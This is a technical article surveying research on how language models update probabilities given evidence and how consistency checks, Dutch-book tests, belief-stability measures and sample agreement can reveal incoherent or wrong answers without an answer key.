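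Warning Qwen3-8B that its previous assessment might be wrong or outdated reduced the pull of the old number by 1.3 points but slightly increased the average error. A simple rule worked better. It let the earlier assessment influence the new estimate only if at least two more of the patient's measurements had moved in the same direction as the resulting change than in the opposite direction. This reduced the share of changed estimates that were harmful from 60% to 47%, but the rule let the earlier assessment count in only 6% of cases.

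### Something learned and something someone said

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether the source of a statement affects how models make everyday inferences. For example, if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas, it has probably rained, but learning that a water-splashing festival is taking place nearby makes rain less likely. Each test item has a scene, a claim about it, one sentence that makes the claim more likely and one that makes it less likely. The prompt introduced each of these two sentences with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

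A rational reader may give the second version less weight. Suppose you hear that someone said there were metal particles in the pump's oil, and you think there is a 30% chance that this person would say so whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio of the remark is

$$\frac{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8}{0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.86}{0.44} \approx 1.95$$

The remark should raise the probability of a worn bearing from 20% to 33%, while the inspection report would raise it to 50%. If the speaker were less reliable, the remark should raise the probability by less, but it should not lower it. Confidence should fall only if the speaker is more likely to mention particles when there are none than when there are some, or if "someone said" suggests that the writer doubts the remark.

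Jhang tested 15 setups, some of which ran the same model in different ways. The models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All the setups moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points per sentence. In 13 of the 15, the hearsay version moved them less, by 2 to 9 points. The exceptions were GPT-OSS-120B, where the difference was too small to be reliable, and a small Qwen model.

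In the seven setups that Jhang ran locally or through command-line tools, hearsay reduced the models' average movement partly by making movement in the wrong direction more common. These reversals are harder to defend than smaller movements in the right direction, which could be a sensible discount for hearsay. The size of the effect also varied for the same model. On the same 120 items, Qwen3-8B gave hearsay 20% less weight through an online service and 9% less on a local computer.

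In some setups, the form of the question mattered more than the source. When Jhang asked for five possible probabilities with weights, instead of a single number, the models gave fewer answers near 0% or 100%. Their average movement per sentence fell by as much as 14 points in one setup and hardly changed in others. Jhang does not say whether any of these movements was the right size, because the human labels give only the direction. The labels are also imperfect. In a check of 20 sentences, Jhang agreed with the label for 17, saw no effect in two and thought that one pointed the other way.

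Models can also let repetition override a sensible judgement about sources, again counting copies of a claim as if they were new evidence. Jhang cites earlier work in which models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals or social media, but switched to the less credible claim once it appeared several times.

### Beliefs that don't reach the decision

A model can update correctly and still fail to act on the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* studies a repeated game in which the best action follows from the payoffs and the opponent's probable move. It compares the actions that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B chose with the best actions given the beliefs in their activations. Acting on those beliefs would have earned the models more in about 95% of games. Llama got only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play, although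 its activations contained nearly all the information it needed.

The researchers found the same gap when they used the models' stated beliefs instead of the probe's results. They needed this check because a probe can find information that the model never treats as a belief, which would make the comparison unfair. When they changed Llama's activations to resemble those for a different opponent, its choices shifted the way they should in around 70% of games, compared with 50% by chance.

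Part of the problem was that Llama favored the label A. It usually chose the best action when that action was labeled A, but was much less reliable when it was labeled B. Llama still favored A when the researchers changed the order of the options. Writing the belief about the opponent into the prompt reduced this bias but did not consistently improve the models' results.

GPT-5.4 mini did better. Acting on its stated beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but the share rose to 28% with a third action. A user who sees such a model revise its probability correctly can't assume that its next decision will reflect the revision.

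### Errors that a test of direction would miss

In Zeng and Zhang's experiment, Qwen3-8B usually changed its estimate in the right direction. It raised the estimate in at least 97% of cases after worsening measurements and lowered it in 87% to 92% of cases after improving ones. Stronger evidence almost always produced an equal or larger change. But the model's estimates also depended heavily on an old number that should have made little difference.

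Different changes to the prompt expose different errors:

| Error | Example with the pump | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The update is too small or too large | The oil report moves confidence from 20% to 25% | Compare the change in log-odds with a known likelihood ratio |
| Later evidence has less effect | The vibration log has little effect only because it arrives in the tenth message | Present equally strong, independent evidence early and late |
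| Good and bad news have unequal effects | Particles raise the log-odds by 2 units, but equally strong evidence against a worn bearing lowers them by 1 | Test evidence in both directions with known ratios |
| An old answer counts as evidence | The model's earlier guess raises its confidence again | Keep the evidence and change only the earlier number |
| The source has the wrong effect | A rumour about particles counts as much as the laboratory's measurement | Keep the statement and change only its source |
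| The belief doesn't affect the decision | The model becomes 80% sure of a worn bearing but orders a new seal | Compare the choice with the best choice given the stated belief |

The first three tests require evidence of known strength, which usually means using an invented world or a game. A tester can change an old number or a source in ordinary documents, even when nobody knows why the pump failed. The tester still has to decide whether the change should affect the model's belief, and by how much.

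## What consistency checks reveal where answers cannot be verified

A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage must be wrong about at least one of them. Fluri and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general method. A tester chooses inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that stand in some relation $P$, which a person can verify, and works out a relation $Q$ that the true answers $y_1, y_2, \dots$ must then satisfy:

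$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(y_1, y_2, \dots)$$

Here $P$ is the claim that the first event can't happen without the second, and $Q$ is the claim that the second is at least as probable as the first. A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong, because the 50% may be too high, the 40% may be too low, or both may be wrong.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues first tried the method on chess engines. People can't grade the individual moves of an engine that plays better than any human, but the rules of chess imply that certain positions should get the same evaluation. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation of the game. Rotating a board with no pawns and no castling shouldn't change it either.

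The chess engine Leela Chess Zero scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Rotating or reflecting the board changed Leela's score by more than 0.05 in 20% of 200,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In one severe failure, on a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move, then gave Black a 0% chance after that move. Searching eight times as many positions before each evaluation made failures only 3 to 6.6 times rarer.

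In the next test, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 forecast 50 quantities that can only move in one direction, such as the number of people who have climbed Everest, for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The violation score is $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the forecasts and the correct order, and a score above 0.2 counts as a strong violation. GPT-3.5 had strong violations for 42% of the quantities and GPT-4 for 16%. These figures understate how often the models put forecasts in the wrong order, because swapping two neighbouring years gives a score of only 0.05.

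This test shows incoherence but not how a model responds to evidence, since only the year changes. The bail test comes closer to showing that. GPT-3.5 decided whether to release 1,560 suspects, and Fluri and colleagues gave each suspect five worse and five better criminal records, for example by adding a conviction or replacing a felony with a misdemeanour. A worse record is evidence against release, so it shouldn't make the model more likely to grant bail.

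Decisions moved the wrong way for 78 suspects, or 5%. The paper's main text describes all 78 as denials that changed when the record got worse, but according to its appendix, the count includes changes in both directions and changes involving "undecided". Only three were outright switches from denial to approval, and seven went from approval to denial. The count also depends heavily on the settings, since the total was 21 at a setting that adds more randomness to the model's answers.

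### Fixing one inconsistency at a time

If learning to obey one rule made a model obey the others, a tester could check a few rules and trust the rest. To test this, Fluri and colleagues told the models to write down the opposite of each question and consider both before answering. The table gives the share of strong violations, with randomness set to zero.

| Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, told to consider the opposite | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite |
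|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100% | 53% | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 31% | 41% | 13% | 17% |
| Related forecasts obey Bayes' rule | 69% | 51% | 59% | 69% |

The instruction improved consistency on negation but made both models less consistent when the wording changed. Fluri and colleagues treat this as a small piece of evidence that improving one kind of consistency need not improve the others. There were only 51 question sets for Bayes' rule, and GPT-4's rise in inconsistency there amounts to five sets. GPT-3.5 improved on Bayes' rule, and GPT-4 improved on all three rules with more randomness.

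*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports a similar pattern from training. After Qwen3-8B learned to forecast, its violations of the rule for "A and B" fell by 75%, but its negation violations rose by 46%. A model can therefore pass the checks its developers used and still fail others.

One way around this is to test every rule at once, which the theorem behind Dutch books makes possible (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If no set of bets can guarantee a profit against a model's answers, no further test of those answers could reveal an incoherence.

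*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this test to 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, using questions about a stock's return the next day. One model gave probabilities of 40.0% and 38.3% to two ranges that don't overlap, but 81.7% to the two combined. Someone who staked a third of a dollar on each range and a third against the combination would gain 1.1 cents whatever the return was. The average guaranteed profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The test also worked for returns ten years in the future, which nobody can score yet.

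*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) found that larger models were sometimes less consistent than smaller ones from the same family.

### Systems that answer with a probability

A typed-decision model answers a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text. Other software can then act on the number, for example by sending a case to a person if the probability is too low. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) compared one such model, Jev, with Qwen3.8-27B answering without reasoning. Each of their 160 items has exactly one correct label out of three, such as whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked separately whether each label was correct and whether it was incorrect.

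| | Jev | Qwen, token probabilities | Qwen, stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of "is X" plus "is not X" from 100% | 6 points | 29 points | 12 points |
| Pairs with both answers on the same side of 50% | 32 of 480 | 200 of 480 | 57 of 480 |
| Checks in which a label was over 5 points more probable than a broader claim it implies | 8.4% | 14.5% | Not tested |

Li, He and Li asked Jev every question twice to see how much its answers varied by chance. This variation alone would produce a gap of about 1 point, so most of the 6-point gap is real incoherence.

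Qwen's token probabilities favoured "no" for both a label and its negation in 196 pairs, whereas its stated probabilities more often favoured "yes" for both. Both measurements came from the same model, so the method must explain part of the incoherence. Matta and colleagues note that a failed consistency check shows that at least one of two assumptions is false: that the model's beliefs are coherent, or that the method measures them faithfully. When they asked Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking for its confidence in each of its different answers to the same question, the total should have been 100% but differed from that by about 500 percentage points on average.

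The three-label design also let Li, He and Li find the direction of a calibration error without an answer key. Each item has exactly one correct label, so one third of the "is X" statements are true. Jev gave these statements overall an average probability of 38%, which is about 5 points too high.

Extra evidence doesn't reliably make a model more coherent. In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026), showing evidence brought the probabilities of "true" and "false" closer to a total of 100% for a Qwen and a Llama model, but further from it for a Gemma model.

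### How well a belief survives other beliefs

A model might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also consider it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, propose a way to measure this difference. They collect the other statements $x$ that the model doesn't reject, test the belief $P$ in the form "Given $x$, $P$", and count how often its probability stays above a threshold $t$:

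$$\text{stability}(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

If the belief about Oslo survives 170 of 200 such statements, its stability is 0.85.

Dies and colleagues estimated these probabilities from the internal activations of 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, they paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They then challenged each belief three times, as a disagreeing user might.

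The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. However, the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and included zero in 24. Movement counted rises as well as falls, so a less stable belief wasn't necessarily one the model gave up.

The method needs some answers in advance, because Dies and colleagues trained their probes on statements labelled true, false or neither. They also stress that a stable belief isn't necessarily reliable. A false belief that survived every correction would be very stable, and a model should sometimes revise its beliefs. The stability measure counts every drop below the threshold the same way, whether the added statement is good evidence against the belief or irrelevant to it.

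### Alarms for model judges

Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' work, but the judges need checking too. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) checks them by using their disagreements. If two judges give the same work different grades, at least one of them is wrong. With many grades, a tester can check whether any possible answer key would let both judges meet a required standard. If none would, at least one judge falls below the standard, and an alarm goes off.

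In the paper's example, GPT-4 and a human panel each judge 25 pairs of chatbot answers, deciding whether A is better, B is better, or they tie. The judges disagree on 9 pairs. At most one judge can be right about each of those, so at most 50 − 9 = 41 of their 50 grades can be right. If a user requires at least 21 right grades from each judge, the alarm goes off, because that would take 42.

The consistency check can't identify the bad judge, and it misses mistakes that the judges share. The two judges gave 14 and 15 correct grades, as measured by the majority votes of other human experts, far below the maximum of 41 consistent with their disagreements.

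Corrada-Emmanuel uses a different standard, which requires each judge to be right more than half the time on each of the three grades, and reports that the alarm goes off for these 25 comparisons. This is a mistake in the example rather than in the method. If the human panel's grades were the answer key, GPT-4 would be right on 3 of 4 wins for A, 10 of 18 wins for B and all 3 ties, so both judges would pass and the alarm should not go off.

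### Testing a claim that nobody can verify

Few of these tests add one piece of evidence and check whether the model's confidence rises or falls. A tester could do this with a case of disputed authorship. Suppose some historians think that a schoolteacher, Anna Reed, wrote an unsigned pamphlet in 1792, but nobody can confirm it. The tester gives a language model the known facts. An archivist then finds a letter in which Reed uses a rare phrase that also appears in the pamphlet.

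1. **Fix the claim.** Ask every time for the probability that Reed wrote the pamphlet, in a new chat.
2. **Label the letter.** Three historians read the file separately, without seeing the model's answers. Each decides whether the letter supports Reed's authorship, given everything in the file and how the archivist found the letter. Continue only if all three agree that it does.
3. **Prepare a placebo.** This could be a note of the same length about how a library rebound the pamphlet in 1950. The historians should agree that it has no bearing on the claim.
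4. **Prepare a copy.** Add a transcript of the letter, clearly labelled as one, after the letter itself.
5. **Ask ten times** for each version.

The new chats in the first step prevent the model from adjusting its second answer to fit its first. When Andrews and Sarkar put all their questions about a stock in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent. More coherent answers aren't necessarily better. In *Time as Structure* (2026), GPT-5.4 contradicted itself on four of seven legal deadlines when it answered six linked questions separately, and on none when it answered them together. But it got five verdicts right when it answered separately and four when it answered together.

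Suppose the test produces these results, with a standard deviation of 6 points between runs:

| What the model reads | Average probability that Reed wrote the pamphlet | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| The file | 62% | |
| The file and the note about rebinding | 61% | No change from 62% |
| The file and the letter | 55% | A rise from 62% |
| The file, the letter and its transcript | 54% | No change from the letter alone |

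The letter should have raised the probability, but it fell by 7 points. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{6^2}{10} + \frac{6^2}{10}} \approx 2.7$$

so the fall is 7/2.7, or 2.6 standard errors. If the letter had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur in about 2% of such tests. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 1 to 13 points, so its size is very uncertain.

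The extra text alone might explain the fall, because even a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment. The placebo is therefore a fairer comparison. The probability here is 6 points, or 2.2 standard errors, lower after the letter than after the placebo, so the evidence that the letter's content caused the fall is a little weaker than the first calculation suggests.

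The transcript tests for a different error, which is treating a repetition as new evidence. The model would have made this error if the transcript had lowered the probability from 55% to 48%, but the probability changed by only 1 point, which is well within chance.

Ten runs of the same prompt measure only random variation, and rewording the question can change the answer more. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same question four times, the forecasts differed strongly in 6% of cases, compared with 31% when they worded it four different ways. It would therefore be better to word the question ten ways and use the same ten wordings for every version of the file.

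Suppose the fall persists. If the historians are right that the letter is supporting evidence, the correct probability must be higher after the letter than before it, so at least one of the model's two averages must be wrong by more than 3.5 points.

The test doesn't show which confidence level is wrong. Perhaps 62% was right and the second figure should have been 75%, or perhaps the first should have been 40% and 55% is right. The test also doesn't rule out Reed as the author, or even show that the model's answer is wrong, since the model put Reed above 50% both times. The model may have been trained on something that the historians missed, such as a report that the letter is a forgery. The sensible next step is to read the model's reasoning about the letter.

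The tester should also add an item that the historians agree counts against Reed, to check whether the model becomes more confident whatever it reads. A tester who checks 100 claims should expect about one to show a fall in confidence of 2.6 standard errors by chance, even if the added evidence has no effect, so any claim that fails needs a second test.

### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

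A violation proves an error only if the rule has no exceptions:

| Rule | Possible exception |
|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | None, if they are exact opposites |
| A forced chess move doesn't change who should win | None |
| The 100-metre record never gets slower | Officials could annul a record because of doping |
| A worse criminal record never makes someone less likely to reoffend | The risk might fall after a certain number of crimes |
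| Evidence that three historians call support makes the claim more probable | The historians may have missed a connection with earlier evidence |

Fluri and colleagues mainly use strict rules, so that every violation is a real error, and accept that they will find fewer errors. For the fourth rule, for example, they asked whether a suspect should get bail rather than whether the suspect would reoffend. They considered it clearly unfair for an extra crime to help someone get bail, but they weren't sure that it always raises the risk of another crime.

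*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) describes similar rules that people could use to challenge an automated decision about them. If two people differ only in a feature known to be favourable, the one with more of it shouldn't get the worse decision. The paper allows some justified exceptions, because many real relationships change direction, as when lenders treat having no loans as a special case.

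The letter test depends on a rule that only usually holds, because even careful historians sometimes mislabel evidence. If their labels are right for 95 of 100 items, a model that responded correctly to every item could still appear to break the rule up to five times. If a model appears to break it eight times, and none of those results is due to chance, at least three are real errors, but the tester won't know which ones.

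## Whether incoherence predicts wrong answers

A failed consistency check proves that at least one of several answers is wrong. Someone who has to decide whether to trust one particular answer needs to know if failing the check makes that answer more likely to be wrong. Developers may want to use the same checks to choose between two models or two prompts. A check can work for one of these purposes and fail for another, as an invented example shows. Two models each answer 100 questions:

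| | Incoherent answers | Wrong among these | Coherent answers | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Model B | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Both together | 50 | 22 (44%) | 150 | 48 (32%) |

Model A is incoherent less often and wrong less often than model B, so the check can be used to identify the better model. But within each model, an incoherent answer is exactly as likely to be wrong as a coherent one, so the check doesn't help a user of model B judge a particular answer. Someone who pooled the two models' answers, as in the last row, would find that incoherent answers are wrong more often, a pattern that doesn't exist within either model.

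### Ranking models

Paleka and colleagues tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They had eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, forecast events from mid-2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The events were too recent to be in the models' training data, but their outcomes were already known. The researchers could therefore compare consistency, which can be measured without knowing the outcomes, with Brier scores, which measure the accuracy of probability forecasts.

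To calculate their measure of inconsistency, the profit a trader could guarantee, they assume an automatic market that starts at the forecaster's probabilities and rewards anyone who moves them toward the truth. The reward is the change in the natural logarithm of the probability of what actually happens. If the forecaster gives probability $p$ to a claim and $q$ to its negation, the best guaranteed profit is

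$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

If the claim has a probability of 50% and its negation 60%, the trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and makes a profit of 0.010 whether or not the claim is true. If it is true, the trader loses 0.107 on the claim and gains 0.117 on its negation. If it is false, the trader gains 0.096 on the claim and loses 0.086 on its negation.

Forecasters with lower average violations had better Brier scores, and the correlation was strong. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have inflated the correlation. Violations of the rule for conditional probabilities had a correlation above 0.9 with forecasting performance, while violations of other rules correlated only weakly with it. One likely reason is that a forecaster who always answers 50% violates this rule but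 passes the negation check.

These forecasters range from small open models to o1-preview, so many tests of general ability would probably rank them similarly. Despite the correlation, making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, as GPT-4o-mini's adjusted forecasts showed.

Computer programs allow a cleaner test, because anyone can run two of them and see whether they do the same thing. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, asked 16 models to write ten programs for each of several hundred short Python tasks. They define incoherence $I$ as the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on a randomly generated input. The error $E$ is the probability that one sampled program gives the wrong output. They prove that

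$$I \le 2E$$

If two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that they disagree is therefore at most the probability that the first is wrong plus the probability that the second is wrong, or $2E$. If 30% of comparisons show a disagreement, $E$ is at least 15%.

Valentin and colleagues then ranked the 16 models by how many tasks produced any disagreement, and again by how many produced any error. The two rankings correlated at 0.92 on one set of tasks and 0.94 on the other, so a developer without an answer key could have used disagreement to put these models in nearly the right order.

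### Ranking settings by how predictably a model's beliefs change

The Martingale Score of He and colleagues compares settings, meaning combinations of a model, a prompt, a way of reasoning and a type of question. In each setting, they record a model's belief before and after a piece of reasoning for over 100 questions and fit a straight line:

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\,b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

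The score is the slope $M$, which should be zero if the direction of change is unpredictable, as the martingale property requires. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% moves up 6 points more, on average, than one that starts at 20%. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment.

The tests covered six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of Llama 4, on forecasts, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about which papers a conference should accept. The models received no special prompt, a prompt to question their own views, or a prompt to argue only for what they already believed. With step-by-step reasoning, the score was positive in 51 of 54 settings. All three exceptions came from paper review with the one-sided prompt, even though that prompt should have produced the most entrenchment. When two copies of a model debated forecasting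 questions, 12 of the 18 scores were negative, but none of the 18 differed significantly from zero.

Settings whose scores were further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores. For forecasts with step-by-step reasoning, the fitted line gives a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a score of zero and slightly above 0.25 at a score of 0.04. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so these models barely beat that strategy even without entrenchment. He and colleagues write in one figure caption that the relationship is positive "across all setups", but they acknowledge in their limitations that they did not demonstrate it for paper review, where they suggest acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers. The evidence for a link with accuracy therefore comes from forecasting.

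It's also unclear whose beliefs the score measures, because a separate judge model, usually GPT-4o, reads the reasoning and gives its own probability for the claim after each step. The judge's numbers correlated with those of two human readers at 0.88 and 0.72, but on only about 20 problems each. People and judge models could also make the same mistake, such as taking a cautious opening for real doubt.

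A small amount of such caution would be enough to produce the observed scores. Suppose a model has settled on 80% for one claim and 20% for another, but opens both answers politely, so the judge reads 77% and 23%. One step later, the judge reads 80% and 20%. The changes are +3 and −3 points across a 54-point difference in starting beliefs, which gives a score of 6/54, or 0.11. The average on r/ChangeMyView was 0.10. This model would look entrenched although it never changed its mind. (Random errors by the judge would usually have the opposite effect, since a starting belief that the judge reads too high will seem to fall afterwards.)

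A perfect Bayesian can also get a positive score if its starting probabilities are too close to 50%. Suppose the claims it puts at 70% are true 90% of the time, and the claims it puts at 30% are true 10% of the time. Decisive evidence will then move the higher group up by 20 points on average and the lower group down by 20, which gives a score of 1 even though every update is correct. The score in this case reveals a problem with the starting probabilities, which is still worth knowing about, but not a failure to respond to evidence.

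These experiments measured the model's belief before and after it reasoned, without giving it any external evidence in between, which He and colleagues leave to future work. Their score also has to be computed over many questions, so developers can use it to identify prompts to avoid, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to distrust a particular answer.

### When growing certainty is a good sign

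Reasoning can make a model more certain of a wrong answer, so a user who takes greater certainty as a sign that the answer is right may be misled. Suppose B is correct, and reasoning changes a model's probabilities for A, B and C from 50%, 30% and 20% to 80%, 10% and 10%. Their entropy falls from 1.49 to 0.92 bits, even though the probability of the correct answer drops from 30% to 10%.

In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in 16 open models. They stopped each model at several points in its reasoning and sampled many endings to estimate the probability of each answer. They then correlated the entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. A positive correlation means the correct answer tended to become more probable as the model became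 more certain.

| Model | School maths problems | Competition algebra |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

In several base models, which have learned only to predict text, answers were more likely to be wrong when the model grew more certain. Further training on instructions and correct solutions usually fixed this on the easier problems. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that such training links the steps of a solution to the right answer, which text prediction alone does not do.

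The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants a warning signal. The distilled DeepSeek model had one of the strongest positive correlations on school maths and the strongest negative one on competition algebra. A user who learned on easy problems to trust the model's growing certainty would be misled on hard ones, where answers are also harder to check. All of these models are small by current standards. Competition algebra is easy for today's strongest models, but other problems will be hard for them.

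### Flagging single answers

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether incoherence is a sign that an individual answer is wrong, using seven recent models. In one item, the prompt states that several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and gives how often each was right in the past. Potash then asks, in separate chats, for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful or careless, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is known to be careful and if it is known to be careless. By the law of total probability, the first answer should equal the average of the two conditional answers, weighted by how likely the newspaper is to be careful or careless.

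With the correct values, that average is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Suppose a model gives 40% when asked directly, but its other answers combine to 31%. Potash measures this gap in log-odds and calls it the residual. With natural logarithms, the log-odds are −0.41 for 40% and −0.80 for 31%, so the residual is 0.39.

A residual can come from unstable answers rather than conflicting beliefs. To separate the two, Potash asked some items in three wordings. If the residuals are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, they average out, and asking several times would solve the problem. If they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the conflict persists however the question is worded. With $\bar r_i$ as the average residual on item $i$ and $\sigma^2$ as the variance between wordings, the persistent part is

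$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\sigma^2}{3}}$$

The subtraction is necessary because an average of three noisy numbers still contains a third of the noise variance.

The error columns show how far the direct answer was from the truth when the residual was at most 0.1 and when it was above 0.5. An error of 0.41 is the difference between 50% and 60%, and an error of 1.68 is the difference between 50% and 84%.

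| Model | Average residual | Persistent part | Error, small residual | Error, large residual (number of cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.56 (2) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 (4) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.75 (16) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.15 (20) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 1.68 (25) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.85 (26) |
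| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.89 (32) |

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The invented models A and B lacked this relationship. However, the most coherent models produced very few large residuals to learn from. Gemini and GLM had the same average residual but overall errors of 0.73 and 0.41, so the residual is an imperfect way to rank models.

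Potash points out that arithmetic guarantees part of the relationship, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The direct answer may still be the better of the two. When the residual was large, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct answer in 64% of cases for Gemini, but in only 28% for Haiku. A user would need to know which answer is usually closer for a given model before deciding which to keep.

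Another part may come from mixing easy and hard items. When the prompt stated every probability for a simple calculation, the models were almost perfectly coherent. Residuals were much larger when the models had to interpret phrases such as "most sources are careful" or combine several linked claims. Errors were also larger on verbal items, partly because "usually" doesn't stand for an exact number. A user can see that a question is vague without running a coherence test, so the test would be more impressive if it found the bad answers among equally vague questions.

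The correlations with error also come from only one wording, so they don't distinguish persistent conflict from instability. Asking the same question several times might have found many of the same errors.

Reasoning length was not a reliable guide to coherence, so it could not replace the test. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. When rewording a question made a model reason for longer, its answers became neither more nor less coherent.

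In code, a task can be flagged if any of the programs a model writes for it disagree. On two sets of tasks, Valentin and colleagues found disagreement in 69% and 66% of the tasks for which a model wrote at least one wrong program. For GPT-4o, the share of such tasks detected rose from 33–40% with two programs per task to 70–72% with ten and 81–82% with fifty.

Valentin and colleagues say that their method produces no false positives. This is true of tasks, but a flagged task can still include correct programs. If nine programs are right and one is wrong, the method flags the task, and someone who then discards a program at random will usually discard a correct one. The proof also assumes that each input has only one correct output. If a task asks for "any city in Indonesia", two correct programs can disagree.

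Programs for a task with no flag could still be wrong, because they sometimes shared the same bug. On the harder set, the average error was 30% across all tasks and 19% on tasks where all ten programs agreed.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a coherence check flags half of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
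|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Right | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 flagged answers, 100 (56%) are wrong. An expert who checked 180 answers chosen at random would find only about 36 errors, so the flag is a good way to decide which answers to check first. However, the lack of a flag is a poor reason to trust an answer, because another 100 errors are unflagged, and 12% of unflagged answers are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

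The same check is less useful for a more accurate model. If only 20 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, it would flag 10 of them along with 98 right answers, so 91% of its warnings would be false alarms. As models improve, a check must flag fewer right answers to remain useful.

### The cheaper signal

A coherence test is worth the extra work only if it predicts wrong answers better than agreement between samples does, since measuring agreement requires no related questions or labels for evidence. In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 130 questions, five times each, and took each model's most common answer to each question.

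| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five answers differed | 61 | 38 | 62% |
| All five agreed | 40 | 381 | 10% |

Flagging answers with any disagreement therefore caught 60% of the errors and wrongly flagged 9% of the right answers, slightly better than the invented check.

These figures overstate how well the method works. In 30 of the 130 questions, the model had to follow an instruction, such as writing a sentence without digits. A program checked whether each reply obeyed, and Arana and colleagues counted two replies as different only if one obeyed and the other didn't. For these questions, the signal therefore already included information about the correctness it was supposed to predict.

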